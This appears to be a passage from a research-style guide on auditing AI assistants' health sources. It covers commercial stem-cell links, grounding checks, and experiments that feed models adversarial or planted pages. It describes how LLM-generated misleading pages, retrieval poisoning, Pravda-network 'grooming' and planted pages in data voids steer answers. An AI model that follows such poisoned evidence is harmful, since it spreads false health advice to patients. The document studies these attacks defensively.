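Stem cell treatment is a good subject for an audit because there is legitimate research on it, but clinics also sell unproven versions. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" and "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?", and also asked about cerebral palsy. They ran the queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, 23.4% of which went to for-profit businesses selling treatments. The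 study appeared in a BMJ journal, *Connections Digital Health & AI*, and the university described it in *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The university's account, dated 5 November 2026, names the chatbots but not their versions, so these figures are hard to attribute to a particular model. The links suggest that the chatbots were searching the web, although a model can also produce a web address without searching.

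The six chatbots were asked the same questions, but the share of their links that went to sellers ranged from under 1% to more than 50%. These shares average 19.6%, below the 23.4% for all links combined, so the chatbots that favoured sellers must also have tended to give more links. Research institutions supplied 49.1% of all links, news media 11.9%, community organisations 9.7%, and government and other public institutions 3.7%.

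Of the for-profit links, 17.3% (about 200) went to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. The clinics would pass the rule against sources that sell the treatment under discussion, because they don't sell stem cells, but they still gain if a parent worried about autism visits their website. The rule should probably also cover anyone who sells a treatment for the same condition.

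Jeremy Snyder, the health scientist who led the study, said the chatbots presented information as "a sort of ground truth" with a small link to a source that appeared reputable. He advised users to consider the motives of whoever is behind the link. This is harder when the link leads to a clinic that has adopted the language of research, as sellers of unproven stem cell treatments do, according to the study.

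ChatGPT cited a better mix of sources on ordinary health questions in Jacques and colleagues' audit. They drew 100 questions at random from a Google collection of common health searches, and classed 75.7% of the 615 sources cited by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro as coming from established institutions. Government bodies accounted for 19.3%, and the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic together for almost another 20%. The 75.7% also includes Wikipedia, the most-cited source at 10.7%, and without it the figure would be 65%. Websites of professional practices, the category closest to the stem cell study's for-profit providers, made up 11.9%, about half of ChatGPT's 24% on stem cells. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different categories and perhaps different versions of ChatGPT, but it suggests that an assistant that cites respectable sources on everyday questions can still do badly on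 a subject where sellers are active, and that an audit limited to everyday questions would miss this.

### Compared with the sources in ordinary search

A bad source in an assistant's answer may come straight from the search results, or the assistant may have chosen it over better ones. To tell which happened, an audit needs ordinary search results for the same questions, collected at about the same time.

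Hu and colleagues made this comparison for 1,508 questions on 8 and 9 April 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them. The researchers rated the credibility of the 144 most frequent domains by hand, placing social media and online shops in the lowest group. That group accounted for 17% of AI Overviews' citations to the rated domains, compared with 35% of the ordinary results. Even so, low- and medium-credibility sources together made up nearly half of the AI Overviews' citations. The ratings covered only the most frequent domains, so they would have missed a new shop like Ulvexa's.

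Agnoli and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about 17 months later. Between 16 and 18 September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's published set for testing AI models on realistic health conversations. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and those with citations had 8.5 sources on average. The AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results. The Cleveland Clinic made up 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the AI Overviews' citations, and the share for Britain's National Health Service fell from 3.1% to 1.5%. The commercial publishers WebMD and Healthline were more common in the AI Overviews than in the ordinary results.

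The ordinary results also scored higher on four of six credibility criteria, which the team took from the JAMA checklist and from HONcode, a code of conduct for health websites. The largest gap was in whether a page had a qualified author or reviewer or came from a government or academic publisher. On average, 64% of the ordinary results met this criterion, compared with 59% of the pages in AI Overviews. That difference is small, so "worse sources" would be a strong description of the pages in AI Overviews.

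Differences in method could explain why the two audits disagree. Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the whole first page of results, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the top five, where Google's ranking should be best. Hu and colleagues also rated social media as low in credibility, which lowered the score for ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues left out videos and the forum threads they could not retrieve, so they may have removed many of the pages that made ordinary search score poorly in 2025. The HealthBench questions were also longer than typical searches, and Google may have changed its system between the audits. A developer shouldn't treat either result as a general rule.

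Research on malicious websites has produced a similar disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search products with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, most built from terms trending in the United States in July and August 2025. They counted a domain as unsafe if at least two security companies had flagged it. Unsafe domains made up 0.23% of Google's results and 0.42% of Bing's. The AI products ranged from 0.23% for Perplexity to 0.34% for Grok 3 and Copilot, with ChatGPT (GPT-5 Instant) at 0.32%. By this measure, AI search was about as safe as ordinary search, but Zhang and colleagues say earlier research found more malicious sources in AI search.

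An audit's results depend heavily on where its queries come from. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, took 100 websites they had confirmed were harmful, such as phishing pages, and had GPT-4o extract five keywords from each. Around the end of 2024, they entered the keywords into seven AI search products. A harmful site appeared somewhere in 47% of the responses, and 34% cited one in the answer. ChatGPT Search, which then ran on GPT-4o, retrieved a harmful site for 61 of the 100 keyword lists but cited one in its answer for only 21. When the researchers rephrased the keywords as natural questions, these numbers fell to 40 and 9. The product was therefore filtering out many of the harmful sites it found, and an auditor who recorded only the final citations would have underestimated how much harmful material its search returned.

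Working backwards from bad sites produces far higher rates than using trending searches, a large share of which were about entertainment and sport. Neither approach is wrong, but we can learn little about health from either. Both studies use "unsafe" to mean phishing, malware and similar threats, so the Ulvexa shop could pass every security check while giving bad advice about children.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 37% of the domains in their data appeared only in the AI products' citations. On average, the AI products cited 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a page of ordinary search results, and most of them tended to cite less popular websites. So a developer can't predict an assistant's sources by looking up the question on Google. The less popular sites might include a specialist charity that ordinary search ranks low, or a supplement seller's blog.

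### Whether the page supports the sentence

To measure grounding, an auditor splits each answer into statements, opens the pages the assistant cites for each statement, and decides whether any of those pages supports it. A page can support one statement but not the next, so a single verdict for the whole answer isn't enough.

Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier called HallOumi to check whether cited pages supported the statements in AI Overviews. Only half of the 24,060 statements could be scored. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation, 17.8% were headings or conversational text, and 10.9% cited at least one unreadable page and no readable page that supported them. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the scored statements as supported.

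That figure is too low, because the classifier was stricter than people. Two human coders checked 100 statements, and HallOumi marked as supported only 76.1% of those the coders considered supported, along with 9.1% of those they considered unsupported. If the true share of supported statements is *p*, the classifier should report 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to the observed 0.471 gives *p* = 0.380 / 0.670, or about 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction relies on so few hand-checked statements. Results from any automated grounding check should be corrected in this way, and checking a few hundred statements by hand would narrow the interval considerably.

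AI Overviews also had no citations more often when answering high-risk questions (17.6%) than low-risk ones (6.4%). Part of this difference was due to the length of the questions. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%.

Other measurements of grounding vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Jacques and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation, as finding that 50% to 90% of health responses from language models were not fully supported by their sources, and BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) gives the same range. This counts whole responses, so a response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If 90% of statements are supported and errors are independent, a response containing ten statements has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of being fully supported, so about 65% of such responses would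 fail. The range also doesn't distinguish models that searched the web from those that wrote references from memory, so it is a poor guide to today's web-searching assistants.

The same caution applies to an audit in BMJ Open. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that researchers tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025 with ten questions in each of five subjects, and asked them for scientific references. Half of the answers were inaccurate and incomplete. References averaged 40% for completeness, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. It isn't clear whether web search was on, but the chatbots invented some citations, which suggests that they wrote at least part of their reference lists from memory.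 PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* explains that the questions were deliberately adversarial. The models were also old even then (the Grok version dated from August 2024). Stem cells were among the chatbots' worst subjects and vaccines among their best. A data void could explain that gap, since vaccines have a large supply of good pages, but sellers' claims and thin research could explain it equally well.

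In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked both whether each cited source was credible and whether it supported the answer. They asked ten models that searched the web 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from medicine to personal finance. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate. In 27.1%, the source was of an unsuitable type for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question.

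The two faults tended to occur in different models. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. GPT-5 would therefore rank higher than Claude Haiku in an audit of who owns the cited sites, but lower in an audit of whether the sources support the claims. None of the ten models did well on both measures. In most of the models, the share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high for subjects such as medicine, law and finance as for other subjects.

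Differences between companies, rather than between models from the same company, accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that each company's search system matters more than the ability of its models. A developer who switches to a stronger model from the same company may therefore get much the same sources. A language model (GPT-4o mini) judged the sources, though it agreed well with human annotators. The team could download only 58% of the cited pages, and most of the failures were on forums and question-and-answer sites, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher than measured.

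### Whether better citations come with better answers

Agnoli and colleagues tested whether AI Overviews with better citations also gave better answers. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers against the criteria physicians had written for each HealthBench question, which award points for what a good answer should contain and deduct points for misleading or harmful content. On a separate sample of graded answers, GPT-4.1's grades matched physicians' grades slightly more closely than the physicians' grades matched one another.

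The AI Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points came from missing content. The completeness score is somewhat harsh, because the physicians wrote the criteria for longer answers than Google normally gives. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid. For these questions, 22.2% of the AI Overviews made at least one such claim, which is more worrying than the missing content. Encouragingly, when the question described a possible emergency, 94.9% referred people to care with appropriate urgency.

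Better-grounded answers did not score higher for accuracy and completeness. The correlation between the share of supported statements and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. AI Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, against 39.2% for those with citations. The credibility of the sources also had little relationship with the score, with correlations of 0.10 for the HONcode criteria and −0.05 for the JAMA checklist. The researchers suggest that the negative figure may reflect consumer health sites and blogs that routinely name their authors, whether or not the content is correct.

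Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. The web pages may be out of date or lack the consensus advice. Google's model may rely more on its training than on the pages, or it may write the answer first and then look for matching citations. Measurement error could also hide a real relationship, since the classifier missed about a quarter of the supported statements and could not score half of the text. For short, single questions, the correlation with grounding rose to 0.06, still very weak.

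The finding may not carry over to data voids. HealthBench questions mostly concern medicine that probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model can give a decent answer whatever it retrieves. It has no such knowledge of Ulvexa, so its answer would have to come from the seller's pages, and an assistant that followed its sources more faithfully would repeat more of the advertising. A test set for data voids should therefore have its own check of whether answers are right, with a clinician deciding in advance what a good answer would contain. For Ulvexa, a good answer might state that no independent source has assessed it.

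Comparing two answers to the same question is an easier way to find errors. Hu and colleagues found 322 searches for which Google displayed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, and in 32.3% of them the two were inconsistent. Most of the mismatches involved numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts. Outright contradictions were rare, at 1.8%, but one concerned whether feta cheese is safe in pregnancy, where a wrong answer could expose someone to listeria. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but this method can miss errors that both answers share, especially if they draw on the same seller.

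Only 11% of the AI Overviews in that audit advised consulting a health professional, even as an option. The team also asked some questions in neutral, positive and negative wording, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants, and found no significant relationship between the wording and the tone of the answer. That is reassuring for mild differences in phrasing, but asking whether juice is "unsafe" is much less loaded than asking why doctors are hiding a cure.

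### From commercial links to data voids

A clinic's page can end up in an answer for at least three reasons, and the link looks the same in each case. The fact that 23.4% of stem cell links went to sellers is therefore not enough on its own to show a data void.

| What a search for better pages turns up | Likely reason for the clinic's link |
|---|---|
| No reliable page that answers the question | A data void |
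| Reliable answers that rank far below the clinics | Sellers optimise their pages better, or the ranking is poor |
| Reliable answers near the top of the results | The assistant selected badly |

To distinguish these cases, an auditor can enter the question into the search engine behind the assistant and again count the reliable pages that answer it. If the first ten results include none, the auditor can then search the websites of health agencies and specialist medical societies directly, or look by other routes. A good page that turns up only this way points to a ranking problem. The assistant may have rewritten the question before searching, so the auditor should also run the assistant's own search queries if they are visible.

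The stem cell results don't seem to come from a simple lack of good sources. Nearly half the links went to research institutions, and Claude and Grok found enough other material that they rarely cited sellers. If sellers had written everything on the subject, each chatbot would have had to cite them or cite nothing.

Still, a page from a research institution may not contain an answer. A laboratory's description of a trial in progress is credible and mentions both stem cells and autism, but a parent can't learn from it whether the treatment works. There could be a data void for "Are stem cells good for autism?" even with a great deal of research on stem cells. Somebody would have to read the pages to find it, because classifying links by owner can't reveal it.

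The behaviour-analysis clinics are the best evidence for optimisation. They offered no stem cell treatment and, according to the researchers, wrote about stem cells only because parents of autistic children search for the subject. But optimisation and weak competition overlap as explanations, because a small clinic's optimised page is much more likely to rank when few reliable pages compete for the same words.

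The stem cell study shows that sellers reach people through several assistants, but it doesn't establish how much of that is due to a data void. A clinic's link beside a false sentence also doesn't prove that the clinic's page caused the error, since the model might have written the sentence from its training data and added the link afterwards. To test whether the page caused the error, a tester has to change what the assistant retrieves and see whether the answer changes.

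## Testing whether an answer follows the bad pages it retrieves

Suppose an assistant tells a parent that a healthy newborn doesn't need the vitamin K injection, and links to a campaigner's page opposing the injection. A tester can find out whether the page caused the error by asking the same question with search off, with live search, and with a fixed set of pages the tester supplies.

A tester can ask the same question with search off, with live search, and with a fixed set of pages. With search off, the model answers from training alone, so if it already gives the false advice, retrieval isn't needed to explain the error. Testing with live search measures the error rate users would encounter, and the search log shows how often a bad page comes back. For the fixed set, the tester bypasses the search engine and gives the model, say, five pages, one of them unreliable. The tester then repeats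 the question, replacing the unreliable page with a harmless one matched for length, position and relevance to the question. If false answers are more common with the unreliable page, that page caused the increase.

A data void has no reliable page to swap in for the bad one, so the fair comparison is with a page that doesn't address the claim, or with no page. Swapping in a good page instead measures how much users would gain if somebody filled the void.

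Developers can run this test by intercepting their own search tool. An outsider usually has to paste the pages into the prompt, and a model may treat text from a user differently from search results.

### How much error the bad pages add

The results combine into one figure, in which the vertical bar means "given":

excess error = P(bad page retrieved) × [P(false answer | bad page) − P(false answer | no bad page)]

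Suppose a developer runs 50 questions four times each with live search, and 60 of the 200 runs (30%) return a bad page. In tests with fixed pages, the model answers falsely 45% of the time when it has a bad page and 15% of the time when it doesn't. The excess error is 0.30 × (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.09, so bad pages add nine false answers in every 100. Removing the bad pages would still leave 15 false answers in every 100, and reducing those would require good pages or a better model.

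Multiplying the average rate of retrieving a bad page by its average effect can underestimate the excess of false answers. For example, the 30% could come from two questions, one that returns a bad page 60% of the time and one that never does. If a bad page raises the rate of false answers by 50 percentage points on the first question and would raise it by 10 on the second, the average effect is 30 points, and multiplying the averages gives 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. But the actual excess is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 for the first question and zero for the second, which averages 0.15. In data voids, bad pages are likely to be frequent and the model is likely to have little other information to use, so a tester should calculate the excess for each question before averaging.

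The retrieval rate has to come from the search log, because assistants cite only some of the pages they find. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in traces of real use, assistants cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of their search results, depending on the platform.

Marking answers as true or false also misses partial shifts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how far a numerical answer moves from the average of the other sources toward the suspect source's figure. It subtracts that average from both the model's answer and the suspect figure, then divides the first difference by the second. If the other pages give an average side-effect rate of 10%, the seller gives 2% and the assistant answers 6%, the result is (6 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.5, meaning the answer has moved halfway to the seller's figure.

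### Why live results can't show the cause

Comparing live runs that returned a bad page with live runs that didn't would be easier than using fixed pages, but it could mislead, because questions that attract bad pages may also be questions the model would get wrong anyway. The runs with bad pages could then contain more wrong answers even if the pages had no effect.

| | Well-covered questions | Obscure questions |
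|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 50 |
| Runs that return a bad page | 10% | 60% |
| False answers, with or without a bad page | 5% | 40% |

Of the 35 runs with a bad page, 30 concern obscure questions, so runs with a bad page end in a false answer 35% of the time, compared with 16% for the other 65 runs. Putting these numbers into the formula gives almost seven false answers per 100 runs caused by bad pages, when the true number is zero.

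A model's error can also be the reason it retrieves bad pages. A model that learned a false claim in training may build its search query around that claim and retrieve pages that agree with it.

### Health questions with known answers

A fixed-page experiment needs questions with settled answers and pages already sorted into helpful and harmful. Several teams have taken both from the Health Misinformation Track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. Each question asks about a treatment, such as "Can pneumococcal vaccine prevent COVID-19?", and has a yes or no answer based on medical evidence. Assessors judged web pages for usefulness, credibility and correctness. Helpful pages agree with the medical consensus, and harmful pages promote the wrong answer. The 2020 collection covers COVID-19 and uses news pages from the first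 months of the pandemic. The 2021 collection covers other treatments, including duct tape for warts, and uses general web pages.

Researchers who compare helpful and harmful pages keep only the questions that have both kinds, so their test sets contain no true data voids. They can simulate one by giving the model only a harmful page.

In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) put 150 of the track's questions to four search engines and seven language models. The models are now dated, with GPT-4 and Llama 3 among the strongest. Between 50% and 70% of the search engines' results gave the right answer. Most of the others gave no answer, and 10% to 15% were wrong. The models answered about 80% of the questions correctly without searching.

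Giving the models passages from Google had mixed results. Under one prompt, the weakest model, text-davinci-002, improved from 36% to more than 70% on the 2021 questions. Under another, four of the five models did worse on the COVID-19 questions with passages than without.

The team also gave each model three passages at once and grouped the results by how many passages were correct. The models hardly ever failed with three correct passages, but their accuracy dropped sharply with none on the 2020 and 2021 questions. The models appear to have inherited errors from the passages, but the passages depended on what Google returned for each question. The few questions that every model got wrong without search also had poor search results. On the 2020 questions, 6% of the top ten results were correct for these questions, compared with 53% overall. Only one to three questions in each set of 50 were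 that hard, so they probably don't explain the whole drop, but they are a real instance of the problem in the invented example.

### What a single bad page does

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (September 2025), Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues removed that problem by choosing the pages themselves. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 22 COVID-19 questions and 27 general health questions, giving each model either no page or one page. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether the answer took the right side. Its judgments agreed well with those of a second automated judge, but an answer could take the right side and still get a dose wrong.

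The team used harmful pages written by people and six kinds of adversarial page, which language models had generated to look credible while misleading the reader. The table shows the percentage of right answers to neutrally worded questions for four of the six kinds.

| Page supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
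| Helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.1 | 6.5 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| Written from scratch to support the false answer | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

On general health questions, one harmful page written by a person cut GPT-4.1's accuracy by 51 percentage points. If live searches returned such a page in 10% of runs, with nothing to balance it, the estimate would be about five extra false answers per 100 runs. GPT-5 was not clearly more resistant, since the two models' margins of error overlap. The other four models followed the same pattern.

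The pages with reversed facts come closest to the ideal test, because each one started as a helpful page and kept its subject. GPT-4.1 was right 98.2% of the time with the originals and 34.5% with the altered versions. Oddly, rewritten pages misled the models less than pages written by people did. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that rewritten pages inherit the weaknesses of their originals, but this can't explain why they misled the models less. Perhaps the model that rewrote them softened the claims.

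*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, used 920 pairs of pages from the 2019, 2021 and 2022 tracks, covering 81 questions. Each pair had one correct page and one incorrect page. GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.5% with no page, 97.5% with the correct page and 64.5% with the incorrect one. GPT-4.1 mini fell much further, from 80.2% with no page to 42.3% with the incorrect page.

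The models were prompted to answer from the supplied page, so a model that repeated the page's error was also following instructions. The right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored within four points of what GPT-4o scored without a page.

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues also calculated how often a model gives a wrong answer after reading an incorrect page, counting only questions it answers correctly without a page. The share was 58.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 31.9% for Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further medical training. This measures inherited errors better than overall accuracy does, because it excludes errors the model would have made anyway.

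### When good and bad pages arrive together

A real search usually returns a mixture of helpful and bad pages. Amirshahi and colleagues gave one of each to GPT-4.1, which they used for all their mixed-page tests. On general health questions whose wording leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time when given only a page written from scratch to mislead it. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when the helpful page came first and 45.0% when it came second. Their abstract concludes that robustness "can be preserved" if helpful evidence is present, which is too generous because more than half the answers were still wrong.

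The order of the pages made little difference to GPT-4.1, but in *HealthContradict* GPT-4o scored 94.5% when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came second. A tester should run both orders.

The proportion of helpful passages matters more than the wording. When eight of ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 often got every question right. When eight came from pages written to mislead and two were helpful, it got about 4% of the general health questions right, even when the wording leaned towards the truth. The majority always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of numbers from that of position. The percentages move in steps of about 4.3 points, which suggests they are based on only 23 questions.

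In a further test, a ranking program picked the ten most relevant passages from the whole collection. The researchers had put in six adversarial pages for every helpful one, so adversarial pages made up 77% of the collection. Adversarial pages supplied 94% of the program's picks for general health, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. The result shows that ranking by relevance doesn't filter such pages out, but it is weak evidence of how often people would come across them on the live web.

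Reliable sources can also disagree with one another. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, November 2025) tested five open models, including Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS-20B, on six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines. The models were given abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, chosen because they were the most similar to the question, contradicted one another most, or contradicted one another least. The researchers then measured how many words each answer shared with official Australian patient leaflets.

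The paper reports that this overlap fell by an average of 18.2% from the most similar abstracts to the most contradictory ones, but the scores in its table give a fall of about 13%. Most of that fall probably isn't due to contradiction, because overlap also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts. Overlap was about 3.5% lower with the most contradictory abstracts than with the least contradictory ones. Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical correctness, since "safe in pregnancy" and "not safe in pregnancy" share almost all their words.

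### Loaded questions, and the COVID-19 gap

Amirshahi and colleagues asked each question in a neutral form and two loaded forms. One loaded form began "My doctor told me that" and asked how the treatment works. In the other, the user had heard that the treatment works but didn't believe it. The first was the misleading form for treatments that don't work, and the second was the misleading form for treatments that do.

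With no page, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general health questions correctly when the wording leaned towards the truth and 66.7% when it leaned away, a difference of seven of the 27 questions. With a harmful page, it answered 50.9% and 32.6% correctly. With a helpful page, it answered 97.4% and 93.0% correctly. One helpful page therefore almost eliminated the effect of the misleading wording, but no such page exists for a question that falls in a data void.

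The paper says this ordering is the same across models and datasets, but its tables contain exceptions. With harmful COVID-19 pages, Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better under the misleading wording (71.2%) than under the truthful one (67.0%). The wordings also differ in more than their assumptions, since one mentions a doctor and asks how a treatment works instead of whether it works.

Bad pages lowered accuracy much less on COVID-19 questions than on general health questions. Part of the reason may be that the COVID-19 pages, which came from news sites, were milder. But the gap also appears with pages written from scratch, where GPT-4.1 was right 19.2% of the time on COVID-19 and 4.4% on general health. GPT-4.1's accuracy with no page was similar on both sets, so the gap isn't explained by the models knowing more about COVID-19.

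Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more to resist misinformation about the pandemic than about warts or pimples. Correct answers about COVID-19 may also have appeared far more often in the training data. Either way, an assistant that usually rejects well-known false claims could still accept false claims about obscure remedies, where data voids are most likely.

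### What makes a page convincing to a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web passages on both sides of contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed older models, including LLaMA-2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which side each answer took. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agrees with it.

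The models' answers agreed more often with passages that addressed the question more directly. Scientific references and a confident style had little effect or a slightly negative one. This favours the Ulvexa seller, whose FAQ page can repeat the parent's question word for word. However, the researchers made the task harder by leaving out the web address and publication date and telling the models to use only the text, so the models couldn't see whether a passage came from a hospital or a shop and favour the hospital.

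Later experiments support the finding about relevance. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with 252,000 trials on six models, in which relevance and position largely determined which source a model cited first. Guerra and colleagues found that pages with an authoritative tone were slightly less likely to be cited in ChatGPT's web searches, with odds about 25% lower.

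Recent models can usually tell which source is more reliable, but they differ enormously in whether they act on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented disputes between two sources and a record of how often each source had been right. In separate requests, they asked each model which source had the better record and which claim it supported. They then swapped the records, which should make a model that relies on past accuracy switch sides.

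| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

GPT-5.4 responded far more to whether reports rested on independent evidence, which shifted its choices by 70.2 points. That sensitivity would help with Ulvexa, where one company wrote all three pages. Independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, perhaps because the track record had already determined them.

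The disputes weren't about health, and real web pages don't arrive with a score for past accuracy. Still, the results suggest that a developer who asks an assistant whether a supplement shop is a reliable source, and gets a sensible answer, has learned little about whether the assistant will discount the shop when it writes. Having the assistant judge its sources before it writes may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial in which GPT-OSS-20B rated the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers, and its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. That is one reason to consider ranking pages by source before the model reads them.

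### Deliberate seeding or a data void?

The best-known argument about chatbots picking up falsehoods from their sources concerns the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in large numbers. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. It believed the falsehoods were part of a deliberate campaign to influence chatbots through their training data or their searches, a tactic often called "LLM grooming".

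*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the audit of 22 April 2025 described earlier, reported much lower figures. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to the network's sites. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. They attributed the references to data voids because the 34 answers came from narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from their own.

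The false answers and the bad links mostly occurred separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about two-thirds of the false answers, while nearly all the links came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, which is 12% of the answers with a link. The other 17 false answers are 4% of the answers without one. The formula gives an excess of 0.08 × (0.12 − 0.04), or roughly 0.6 false answers per 100. This figure has every weakness of live data, and it counts the pages that the chatbots cited instead of the pages they retrieved. It still suggests that most of the false answers had other sources, such as training data, invention or pages that the chatbots used without linking to them.

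Thirteen prompts provide only weak support for the data-void explanation. The 416 answers came from putting the same prompts to each chatbot repeatedly, but three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict every time, so the repeats added little information. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, show that one narrow prompt, NewsGuard's question about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, produced no reference to a Pravda domain. Ten of the 13 prompts were narrow, so if five prompts produced all the links, there would be about a 20% chance that all five were narrow even if narrowness made no difference.

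The researchers also didn't count the reliable pages available for each prompt. They wrote five prompts to match details in Pravda stories, and a search engine will tend to return a page that matches the query's wording, whether or not reliable pages exist. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations, but they think it's unlikely that the chatbots invented the false claims, because several made the same errors and none made up web addresses.

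Seeding and data voids are compatible explanations. Riddle points out that propaganda works best where reliable information is scarce, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes seeding as an attempt to target data voids. The audit's researchers reply that the Pravda sites translate stories in bulk whether or not Western media have covered them, which doesn't look like careful targeting. But a network that publishes millions of pages will have pages in many data voids even if it doesn't target them.

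Whether the falsehoods come from training or search remains in dispute. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's content in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models. This shows that models could have learned from the content, but not that they repeat it. The audit didn't ask the same questions with search turned off, a test that would help separate the two routes.

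The contrast between broad and narrow claims is plausible for health and fits the COVID-19 gap, but the Pravda audit is poor evidence for it. Newspapers and fact-checkers watch Russian propaganda closely, and developers can block a known network by its web addresses, whereas nobody is yet watching or blocking a new supplement shop. Health sellers also have more reason to target particular searches, as the behaviour-analysis clinics did with stem cells. The Ulvexa seller both created the data void and filled it, so seeding and the void aren't competing explanations. Testers can't study that situation using old pages about known treatments, so Guerra and colleagues used invented products and pages of their own.

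## Testing with planted pages

In a planted-page experiment, researchers invent a topic, publish the only page about it and ask assistants about it. This deliberately recreates the Ulvexa situation. Guerra and colleagues drafted 90 topics, kept 56 across business, health, law, politics and technology, and put one page online for each. Each topic used one of the five kinds of data void described earlier. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. Another revived "dropsy", an old word for swelling caused by fluid, as a term for marketing low-sodium meal kits.

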